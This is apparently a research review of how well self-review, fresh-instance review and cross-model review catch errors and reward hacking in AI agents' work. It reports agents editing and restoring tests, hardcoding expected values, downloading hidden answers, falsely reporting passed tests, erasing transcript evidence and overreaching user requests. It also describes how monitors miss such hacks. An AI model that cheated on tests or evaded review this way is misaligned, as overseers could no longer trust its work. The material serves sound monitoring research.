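Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared self-review, fresh-instance review and cross-model review on the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each piece, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing feature. These were ordinary defects, and none involved gaming a test. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song ran each of ten kinds of review three times on every piece, 900 sessions in total, and used a program to match the reviewers' complaints to the 150 planted errors.

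| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by Claude | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh instance of Claude | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, shown the original request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, shown only the work | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the work | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown only the work | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
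| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown the original request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but neither its lead over the fresh instance nor the fresh instance's lead over self-review was statistically significant. With only 30 pieces of work, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. GPT-5.4's advantage was entirely in recall. Given the same prompt, it found about 40% of the errors, compared with 27% for the fresh instance, but Song did not test recall separately.

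Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than self-review, and did worse when it saw the original request. It was a weaker reviewer, and coming from a different developer than the author model didn't make up for that. Only a second round of self-review in the same conversation, which had an F1 of 21.7%, differed significantly from fresh-instance review.

The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work.

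| F1 by type of work | Fresh instance of Claude | GPT-5.4, shown the request | GPT-5.4, shown only the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% |

On tutorials, all six kinds of cross-model review did better than all four kinds of review by Claude. On code, the fresh Claude instance scored highest, and Song suggests that Claude may understand its own programming patterns better than another model does. But when GPT-5.4 saw the request, it found slightly more of the errors planted in code (40.0% compared with 36.7%). Its F1 was lower because more of its complaints matched no planted error. Some of those complaints may have been about real but unplanted bugs, which the matching program counted as false alarms. So the result is a weak reason to prefer the model that wrote the code as its reviewer.

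### What the second review adds

Song also asked what a developer would gain from two reviews instead of one. A fresh instance and GPT-5.4, both shown only the work, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh instances found significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%). But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, finding 82 of 145 errors to their 76 on the 29 pieces without a failed session.

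Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two fresh instances could come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two fresh instances found together.

The counts also give some evidence that using a different model helped. The first fresh instance found 56 errors and missed 94. GPT-5.4 found 29 of those 94, or 31%, compared with 43% of all the errors. The second fresh instance found 8 of the 94, or 9%, compared with either 19% or 25% of all the errors, depending on which of Song's later runs was in the pair. Both second reviewers did worse on the errors that the first had missed, but the drop was proportionally much larger for the second fresh instance.

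The results are similar for Song's measure of overlap, which is the percentage of errors found by either review that were found by both. Overlap averaged 52% between two fresh instances of Claude and 46% between a fresh instance of Claude and GPT-5.4. It was 60% between self-review and fresh-instance review, so starting a new conversation apparently did little to change which errors Claude found.

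Even the mixed pair missed many of the same errors. If the two reviewers had found errors independently, they would both have found about 24 (56 × 64 / 150) and both missed about 54. Instead, they both found 35 and both missed 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer turned up only two more errors.

These counts rest on poor records and unchecked matching. The files for Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, only findings that the session running the experiment had transcribed. Song dropped one run of self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The remaining Claude records are unverified. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can credit a reviewer who names the right line but complains about something else. It also compared the wording of complaints with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 reviews in the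 fresh instance's first run were in English.

The fresh instance's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% figure uses the best run. Claude wrote all 30 pieces, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer's results come from its general ability or from how it differs from the author. Claude also planted the errors on purpose, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes without noticing, which another copy would be more likely to miss.

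Song also reanalysed published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in models' answers. There, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the author's model, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Song knew that there were 150 errors to find. A developer reviewing real work doesn't know how many there are, but might try to estimate the total from the overlap between two reviews. This is capture-recapture, the method that the Lucent researchers considered and abandoned. Inspection researchers use it to decide whether to keep looking, as *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains. The less the inspectors' findings overlap, the more defects probably remain.

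The method assumes that reviewer B finds the same share of reviewer A's errors as of all errors. If A finds n1 errors, B finds n2 and m of these are the same, then m / n1 = n2 / N, where N is the unknown total, so

N = n1 × n2 / m

For the fresh instance and GPT-5.4, the estimate is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. A developer who had found 85 would conclude that about 17 remained, when there were actually 65.

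The estimate is too low because the errors A finds tend to be the easy ones, which B is also more likely to find. If a and b are the chances that A and B find a particular error, then on average, with enough errors,

estimate ≈ N × E[a] × E[b] / (E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b))

This covariance equals the covariance of misses in the formula for two reviewers, because each reviewer's chance of finding an error is one minus the chance of missing it. If it is positive, the estimate is too low. In Song's data, the product of the two catch rates is 0.159 and the covariance is about 0.074, so the estimate is 68% of the true total.

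Two copies of one model give an even worse estimate. Song's two fresh instances found 64 errors between them, and their separate counts imply a total of 71 or 77, again depending on which run was second. The developer would expect 7 or 13 errors to remain, but 86 did. Reviewers that share more blind spots find more of the same errors, which makes the work look cleaner than it is.

Some versions of capture-recapture relax its assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, according to whether they allow for differences in bug difficulty, reviewer skill, both or neither. A version that allows for difficulty would suit reward hacks better. The 2014 case study puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, and running four model instances costs less than paying four people. But like Fagan's estimate of recall, these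 versions can't count hacks that every reviewer misses. A developer can learn more by planting known hacks and counting how many the reviewers find, though the result applies only to similar kinds of hacks.

### When Claude and Codex review each other

Song's experiment used only one model as an author. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used two. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without running the code or remembering earlier attempts, and submitted either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests decided whether the final program worked. The models had no visible test suite to game, so this experiment also concerns ordinary bugs rather than reward hacking.

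| Author | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex's drafts improved significantly after either model's review, and more after Claude's. Claude's drafts did not improve after Claude's own review and became significantly worse after Codex's. A reviewer can repair a failing program or break a working one, and the pass rates combine these two effects.

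| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Claude was a better reviewer than Codex on both sets of drafts, leading by 5.2 percentage points on Codex's drafts and 8.6 points on its own. A different model therefore did better on Codex's drafts, while another copy of the same model did better on Claude's. Claude being the better reviewer is a simpler explanation for both results than an effect of whether the reviewer and the writer were the same model. If reviewing its own model's work had put each reviewer at a disadvantage, Claude's lead should have been larger on Codex's drafts than on its own.

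The repairs alone suggest the opposite. Claude fixed 15 percentage points more of Codex's failing drafts than Codex did, while the two fixed the same number of Claude's. But Claude had only ten failing drafts, so a different result on one or two of them could have changed the comparison considerably. The experiment provides good evidence that the reviewer's ability matters, but almost none about the effect of using the same model as writer and reviewer.

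Xiang and colleagues also suggest that Claude checked its work more thoroughly while writing, which left less for a reviewer to find. Claude took 86 seconds per problem on average, compared with 38 for Codex. They read some of the cases and found that Codex tended to rewrite programs it was unsure about. In one, it replaced a working method for calculating medians with one that failed. Claude tended to make smaller repairs, and at least one of its successes only fixed formatting, by removing markers that had stopped the test program from reading the solution.

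A reviewer that only flags reward hacking can't break a program this way, but a false alarm still wastes time and may lead the author to replace sound code. For ordinary bugs, a developer with access to both models could simply have Claude write the code, since its unreviewed drafts passed slightly more often than Codex's drafts did after Claude's review, at about half the cost. The developer would still need to check for reward hacking, because a capable author can still cheat. If the author is the strongest model available, any different reviewer will be weaker, as Codex was here.

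### Separating ability from difference

Experiments with more models can help to separate the two effects. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems in subjects such as maths, logic and general knowledge, and had models judge whether the answers were right. They measured the benefit of checking as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

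Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of a different family check them. The gain was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. More accurate models wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families.

Some of this pattern could arise without shared blind spots. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the author is right 60% of the time, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the author is right 90% of the time, the gain is only 5 points. When a strong model reviews its own answers, most of them are already right, so review can add less. A strong model's wrong answers may also come from harder problems, which would make them harder for any reviewer to reject. Lu and colleagues add that some recent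 models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controlled for both the reviewer's leniency and the difficulty of each author's errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely each reviewer was to accept its own errors than another model's. This is a larger version of the double difference that could test for a blind spot on TRACE.

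All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a reviewer that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of the range and 90% at the high end.

This is the clearest evidence that two copies of a model share blind spots beyond what their general ability would explain. Favouritism is probably not the main cause, because a model that misread an image once usually misread it again. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

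Reward hacks may differ from errors on the medical questions because, as Ozer and Nti found, the instance that writes a hack often knows what it is doing. In those cases, a fresh instance has no misreading to repeat. It could still share the first instance's view that a special case for the test is acceptable, but the medical questions do not measure shared judgements about what counts as cheating.

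### OpenAI's reviewer and its own model's code

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer in everyday use that has the same underlying model as Codex but a different task. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes.

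OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on its own model's code, but acknowledges that the two sets of changes may differ in other ways. The seven-percentage-point gap could mean that the reviewer is somewhat less accurate on agent-written code. It could also come from how developers use agents. For instance, a developer might discard a faulty change from an agent and start again, but repair one they had written themselves. Developers may also give agents different kinds of work.

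The edit rate counts only the comments the reviewer made, not the defects it missed, so it could be 46% whether the reviewer found most of the defects or very few. If the reviewer shared a blind spot with Codex, it would not comment on the defects that both models miss. OpenAI also trained the reviewer to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

A second test comes closer to measuring recall. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer code from OpenAI with known bugs and varied how much it could reason. The reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its recall fell faster on Codex-written code as they reduced the reasoning. A shared blind spot would produce this result, but so would harder bugs in Codex's code. To distinguish the two, OpenAI could have another company's model review both sets. If that model's recall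 fell by the same amount on Codex's code, the bugs would be harder for everyone.

An earlier reviewer model had reported all the known bugs, and people had confirmed them. The test set therefore leaves out any bug that OpenAI's reviewers consistently miss, so the true gap could be larger than measured.

### Experiments with reward hacks

A small experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* tested whether other models catch an agent's reward hacking better than another copy of the agent's own model does. The agent, running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to match customer orders with delivery records. Its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing unfinished orders or by marking them complete without doing the work. It tried to cheat in 14 of 60 runs without being prompted to. The reviewers all received the same evidence and instructions,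 and had to distinguish these runs from honest failures.

| Reviewer | Hacks flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller relative | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the author's model | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |

The results again follow the models' ability at the task. When they did it themselves, Gemini succeeded honestly in nine of ten attempts, the larger Llama in two and the smaller one in none, so Gemini's lead doesn't show that using a different model helped. With another prompt, the author's model flagged 13 of the 14 hacks, but also 20 of the 35 honest failures.

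A weaker reviewer can catch reward hacking that a stronger one doesn't flag. In a follow-up test, a scripted agent raised its score by adding and completing orders that nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders. Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs, but all of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders. Given more detailed evidence, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. The two models together would have caught more than either alone, but a developer could hardly have predicted that from Llama's explanations.

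Reviewers also vary widely when they judge hacks from many sources. Among the six inexpensive models that Quan and colleagues tested on RH-Detect, GPT-5 Nano had the lowest AUROC, 0.817, and flagged 35% of the honest work, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an AUROC of 0.960 and flagged 2%. Replacing a fresh instance of the same model with a different one could therefore make review much better or much worse.

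*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. It paired each of 13 models as a coder with each of the same 13 as a reviewer, so each model's code was reviewed both by a fresh instance of that model and by other models. The coders worked from plans written by another model that had learned to cheat during training, mostly by adding a settings file that made failing tests appear to pass. Hu and colleagues confirmed a hack only if a program detected one of three known tricks in the code, and the code passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter check that blocked those tricks.

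Each reviewer could reject a submission up to four times and send its comments back to the planner and coder. Every reviewer reduced the share of tasks that ended with a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero for all the coders. Even those reviewers rejected some genuine solutions. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues asked coders to inspect their own code before submitting it. This also reduced cheating for every coder, but most coders still produced some confirmed hacks.

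The grid could show whether models are more lenient towards hacks by another copy of themselves, but Hu and colleagues combine each reviewer's results across all the coders, which hides any difference between its own model's hacks and the others'. Each figure in the grid is the share of all tasks that ended with a delivered hack, so a coder that seldom cheats would score well even with a poor reviewer. The figures would have to be adjusted for how often each coder cheated before making the comparison. The hacks also began with the planner's advice, and a model may find its own ideas for cheating harder to recognise.

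The only clear difference among the models that wrote the code was between closed commercial models and open ones. In a simpler accept-or-reject test, reviewers who saw a message that all tests had passed generally accepted more hacks from the closed models. These models may have written more convincing code, which would make their hacks harder for any reviewer to catch.

A reviewer can also catch more of one model's hacks than another's because the two models cheat on different tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed cheating on the single-file tasks from ImpossibleBench without seeing the agents' reasoning. It caught 86% of the hacks by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but 61% of those by models trained to have a particular character. On the multi-file tasks, catch rates also differed between the cheating models, but the gap mostly disappeared when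 the researchers compared only the 70 tasks on which every model had cheated. A reviewer might therefore appear to overlook its own model's hacks only because that model cheats on tasks where cheating is hard to see.

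## What does the reviewer need to see?

A reviewer's ability to spot reward hacking also depends on the evidence it receives. It should have the task, the finished work, a log of the author's actions and a record of how the grader reached its score, and it should be able to run the code. The author's explanations are less reliable, because the author may use them either to admit the hack or to excuse it.

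### The finished code

Finished code is the easiest evidence to supply, and it can expose hacks that hidden tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested whether models can write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read 453 kernels that had passed hidden tests and appeared to beat the standard version. They also saw a reference program and the measured speed and memory use, and they could answer that reading the code was not enough to decide. The audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3% of the kernels.

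Some hacks leave no trace in the finished work. Ghosh found three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. *BenchShield* describes a task in which agents had to match billing records that belonged to the same customer. One agent worked from the records, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks, and a reviewer could not reliably tell them apart from the submitted file alone.

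### The transcript

A full transcript would show both the temporary edit and the download. It also covers the middle of a run, where much of the hacking happens. *BenchShield* examined 314 hacking runs from three public benchmarks. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success came at 76%, usually after legitimate work.

Even the transcript may not be enough for a reviewer to catch hacks. The *BenchShield* model that missed 65% of hacks had the task, the transcript and the result. It judged 40 runs from 26 tasks, some hacking and some honest, three times each, and was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote of its three judgments, it also flagged 62.5% of the honest runs.

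Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because tossing a coin would have been right about half the time. The model flagged honest runs more often than hacks, so something in the transcripts probably misled it. For example, honest agents may look suspicious when their task has an obvious loophole, but the experiment did not test this. The result can't be typical of all transcripts, since Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats in much shorter programs.

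### The grader's source and the outcome record

The model in that test knew whether each run had passed, but not how the grader, the program that scores the work, had reached its result. Suppose an agent working on the sorting function edits a test so that it accepts [5, 4] as the sorted version of [5, 4]. A reviewer can see the edit in the transcript and can tell from the grader's source code whether the grader uses the agent's copy of the tests or a clean one. The outcome record, which lists what the grader read and where the score came from, shows whether the edit affected the score.

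Without that evidence, a reviewer can mistake a failed attempt for a successful hack. In one *BenchShield* case, an agent could not write directly to the folder that held the graded answers. It put its answer there by using an unprotected program that managed its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. The grader rejected the file and gave a score of zero. *BenchShield* still counts this as a violation, but a developer checking whether a score is genuine would need to know that the attempt had failed.

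The opposite mistake is also possible, because a hack may take effect only after the agent has finished. Another agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program also rewrote the robot's description to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would satisfy the physics checks. The agent's own actions looked harmless because it had only edited a file it was supposed to write, and the robot's description didn't change until the grader ran that file. A reviewer could catch this by reading the program and knowing what the grader would do with it.

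BenchShield's full system records events in the testing environment, applies fixed rules to them, and gives separate model instances narrow questions about parts of the evidence. It produced these verdicts on 144 runs:

| Type of run | Runs | Accused of hacking | Not accused | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no known loophole | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Honest, loophole available | 50 | 3 | 37 | 10 |
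| Reward hacking | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The system was right in 121 of the 126 runs on which it gave a verdict, or 96%. If a missing verdict counts as an error, the figure is 84%. Both are far better than 36.4%, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the additional evidence, because the two tests used different samples and the full system also divided the work among several reviewers. The 34 runs with no known loophole were also easy cases, because they only executed the official solutions.

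The full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, although the fixed rules alone finish in under two minutes without a model. Developers also have to convert their tasks to a supported format. If a reviewer sees the grader's source and its comments go back to the author, those comments could reveal hidden tests, and the author could then hardcode the answers.

### The repository and the ability to run code

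Many early code reviewers received only a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds or removes. A diff is quick to read but leaves out the rest of the project, so a reviewer may not see that another file depends on the old behaviour, or that a suspicious-looking function is normal for that project.

Trębacz and colleagues had GPT-5 review recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged its comments. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the repository and could run code. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. The experiment tested ordinary defects rather than reward hacks, and it doesn't separate the benefit of seeing more files from that of running code.

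More access makes a review slower. OpenAI also wants to avoid wasting developers' time on weak comments, so it describes the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A developer who considers an undetected hack worse than an ordinary bug should accept warnings that are less likely to be right.

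Running code can also correct a reviewer that has misread it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models write new tests to close loopholes in programming tasks. A model judge read the tests and decided whether they would block known cheats. In one trial, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were fixed, but running the code confirmed only one. Across 168 pairs of tests and cheats, the judge's verdicts agreed only moderately with the results of running the code (kappa 0.41). Most of the new tests also rejected the known correct solution.

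A reviewer that can run code needs to choose its own inputs, such as [2, 1] for the sorting function, because rerunning the existing tests would only repeat the misleading result. It also needs a sandbox in case the code is harmful.

Running code can give false results too. One script in the audit dropped the parts of a patch that didn't fit the code, reported no error and ran the tests anyway. A reviewer using its results could have mistaken a broken experiment for evidence about the cheat.

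### When less evidence works better

Giving a reviewer more information does not always improve its verdict. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, reviewers of the order-matching task read either the log of the agent's actions or the same log with a list of calculated changes. The list showed, for example, when an agent had marked an order complete without recording any evidence for it. The paper used two prompts, one that named two forbidden actions and one that defined cheating by its effect on the score.

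| Reviewer | Definition of cheating | Evidence | Hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Log and changes | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Log and changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | Log | 11 | 3 |
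| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | Log and changes | 9 | 1 |

The list made Llama accuse more agents of both kinds and made Gemini miss more hacks, even though the list contained nearly all the information needed to identify them. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because there were only 14 hacks. Still, developers should test a new source of evidence before assuming that it helps. Seeing other runs of the same task did improve reviewers' scores on TRACE.

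Anthropic deliberately withholds some information from the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. This reviewer is a separate model instance that decides whether the coding agent may take a risky action without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as commands to run, but not the agent's prose or the results of those calls.

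Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. An agent might write that a file is safe to delete because it created the file, when it had only guessed that it did. Removing the tool results protects the reviewer from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file.

If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, a reviewer that can't see the tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it. But when Anthropic restored the agent's prose and the results, the reviewer did worse on a set of overreaching actions. It had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A reviewer therefore needs to see the original request, even if it doesn't need the agent's account of it.

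The reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it looks at the same evidence again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested it on ordinary actions by its employees, on real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
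|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% estimate may also be too low, because the set contains only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged.

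In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user never mentioned. It could also treat approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no version that did more good than harm. Reviewers on TRACE made a related mistake by approving hacks because the user had accepted the work.

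These figures measure overreach, such as deleting someone else's files, not reward hacking. Auto mode would be a poor defence against the lookup table in the sorting function, because it allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the reviewer. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect those edits later. A developer who wants to catch reward hacking would have to add that inspection.

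### The author's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In it, a model might state directly that it intends to cheat. Ghosh cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the instances of two common coding hacks, compared with 60% for one that read only actions and outputs.

More recent tests found less benefit from showing reviewers the author's reasoning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, three Claude models reviewed hacks on ImpossibleBench with and without that reasoning. In both cases they saw all the messages, tool calls and results. The researchers set each reviewer's threshold so that it would flag 2% of honest work.

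| Reviewer | Effect of showing the reasoning: single-file tasks | Effect of showing the reasoning: multi-file tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Caught more hacks | Caught fewer hacks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No difference | No difference |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No difference | No difference |

Haiku did not see the reasoning in the reviews where it caught only 61% of the character-trained models' single-file hacks. The test covered 526 hacks on single-file tasks and 760 on multi-file ones, so the stronger reviewers' lack of benefit from seeing the reasoning is unlikely to be due to a small sample. These reviewers may have been able to work out from the actions whatever they would have learned from the reasoning.

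Reasoning may matter more to a simple detector. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) used a small model to turn each transcript into numbers, which a simple classifier scored. With the full transcript, it caught 83% of hacks while flagging 5% of honest runs. With only tool calls and terminal output, it caught 8.5% at the same false positive rate. A larger model judge from an earlier project, Terminal Wrench, caught 44% on similarly reduced transcripts. The simple detector seems to have relied on how agents described their work, which would make it vulnerable to an agent that described a hack as normal work.

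The reasoning can also give no sign of a hack. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward conflicted with the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favored longer answers. In another, the model had to compare two equally good responses but was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. A programming task rewarded code only if it passed some tests and failed others.

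The models learned to follow the reward in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task. A monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the final answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. When judging responses, they rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini. On the programming task, some reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code".

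A stronger monitor helped little because the information it needed was not in the reasoning. It did better when the reasoning included a draft of the code, which it could check for errors. A reviewer who saw the finished answers could have caught the overlong ones by counting words. The 18% figure is therefore a reason not to review the reasoning alone, but it doesn't estimate what a reviewer with all the evidence would catch.

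Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more informative through further training. They had a model infer what the reward favoured, added a description of it to some of the training prompts, and taught the models to mention it without being prompted. The monitor then caught 85% of the hacks on average, but on the comparison task it also wrongly flagged more work by models trained on the correct reward.

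A reviewer with the full record of actions therefore does not also need the reasoning. A developer worried about persuasive excuses in the reasoning could have one instance review the work without seeing it and another search the reasoning for admissions of reward hacking. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

### Checks that need no judgement

Some evidence doesn't require judging what the reviewed model intended. A program can compare files before and after a run, repeat the tests on a clean copy, or record every attempt to use the network. These checks give the same result each time, whatever explanation the model offers, but they catch only what their rules describe.

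Ghosh tested such rules in Truthgate, a system that keeps its records outside the agent's sandbox. The rules check for changed test files, new testing tools, network use, interference with the test system, files opened outside the project, and values copied from the tests into the solution. They caught 27 of the 55 cheats that the model judge had caught. The rule about copied values missed special cases that used no distinctive value, such as code that returned 0 whenever a certain input was 0.

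The rules and the judge each flagged five of the 202 honest runs, but most of those flags had a real basis. In all five runs that the rules flagged, the agent had tried to use the network. In three of the five that the judge flagged, the agent had adapted its code to fit a faulty test in the supposedly normal set.

The judge did better than the rules on disguised hacks. Ghosh wrote 140 scripted hacks, some of which encoded the test values or replaced the test file with a link to another file. The judge caught them all and flagged none of 20 harmless decoys. The rules missed values hidden by hashing, which replaces them with a scrambled code, and one case hidden in a separate file.

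The record was more useful for events that the final work did not show. It revealed the three temporary test edits and, in a trial of 40 runs, a network connection that the judge had missed. It also showed that, before running their tests, five agents wrote reports saying the tests had passed. All five corrected their reports after the tests failed, so a reviewer that read only the final reports would have seen nothing wrong.

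An outside record also matters if the agent can edit its own transcript. In a scripted demonstration, an agent sent a secret password over the network and then removed the evidence from its transcript. A simple keyword search of the altered transcript found nothing, but the signed outside record still contained the deleted actions. Removing them from that record made its signature check fail. The outside record is a precaution against possible tampering, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 never tried to alter its transcript in the 40 runs.

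Telling the agent about the record or the review can prevent some cheating too. Without a notice, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks. It cheated on eight when told that an AI would review its work, on six when told that a human would, and on six when told only "This session is recorded." When told not to write special cases for the tests, it cheated on just one. The notices may therefore work as much by making the rule clearer as by making the model expect to be caught. In another test, Ghosh gave Sonnet a tool falsely described as unrecorded, and Sonnet cheated four times but never through that tool.

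### Making the agent declare its purpose

A file comparison can show what a command changed, but not why. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) therefore required an agent to give a reason for every tool call. For shell commands, the agent also had to choose one of seven types, such as collecting information, checking finished work or making a lasting change. The system compared the project's files before and after each call, which could reveal that a command declared as read-only had changed a file.

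The researchers ran two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on the single-file tasks from ImpossibleBench. The agents cheated in 49 of the 400 completed runs. They tampered with the tests in 16 of those runs and fitted their code to the faulty tests in the other 33.

| Model | Cheating runs | Declaration contradicted by file changes | Cheat described in a stated reason | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
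| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31 | 2 | 30 | 1 |

The automatic comparison contradicted the agent in only three runs, all involving edits to the tests. It could not contradict the agents that fitted their code to a test, because they used an editing tool that the system had already labelled as making a lasting change, and their code had changed as declared.

The stated reasons exposed 44 of the 49 runs (90%). One agent, for instance, said it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". But this part of the check still relied on two people to judge whether the reasons described a cheat. Bobadilla and colleagues also don't report the false positive rate, which is how often an honest agent's reasons looked like an admission.

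The system can separately mark any change to a protected file, such as a test, whatever reason the agent gives. Someone must then decide whether the edit was a cheat or a repair. In four of the 49 runs, it could have been either, because the benchmark's test file was broken and could not run.

The table shows how mechanical checks and reviewers could divide the work.

| Type of hack | Mechanical check | What a reviewer still has to decide |
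|---|---|---|
| Changed test left in place | Compare files before and after the run | Was the test wrong? |
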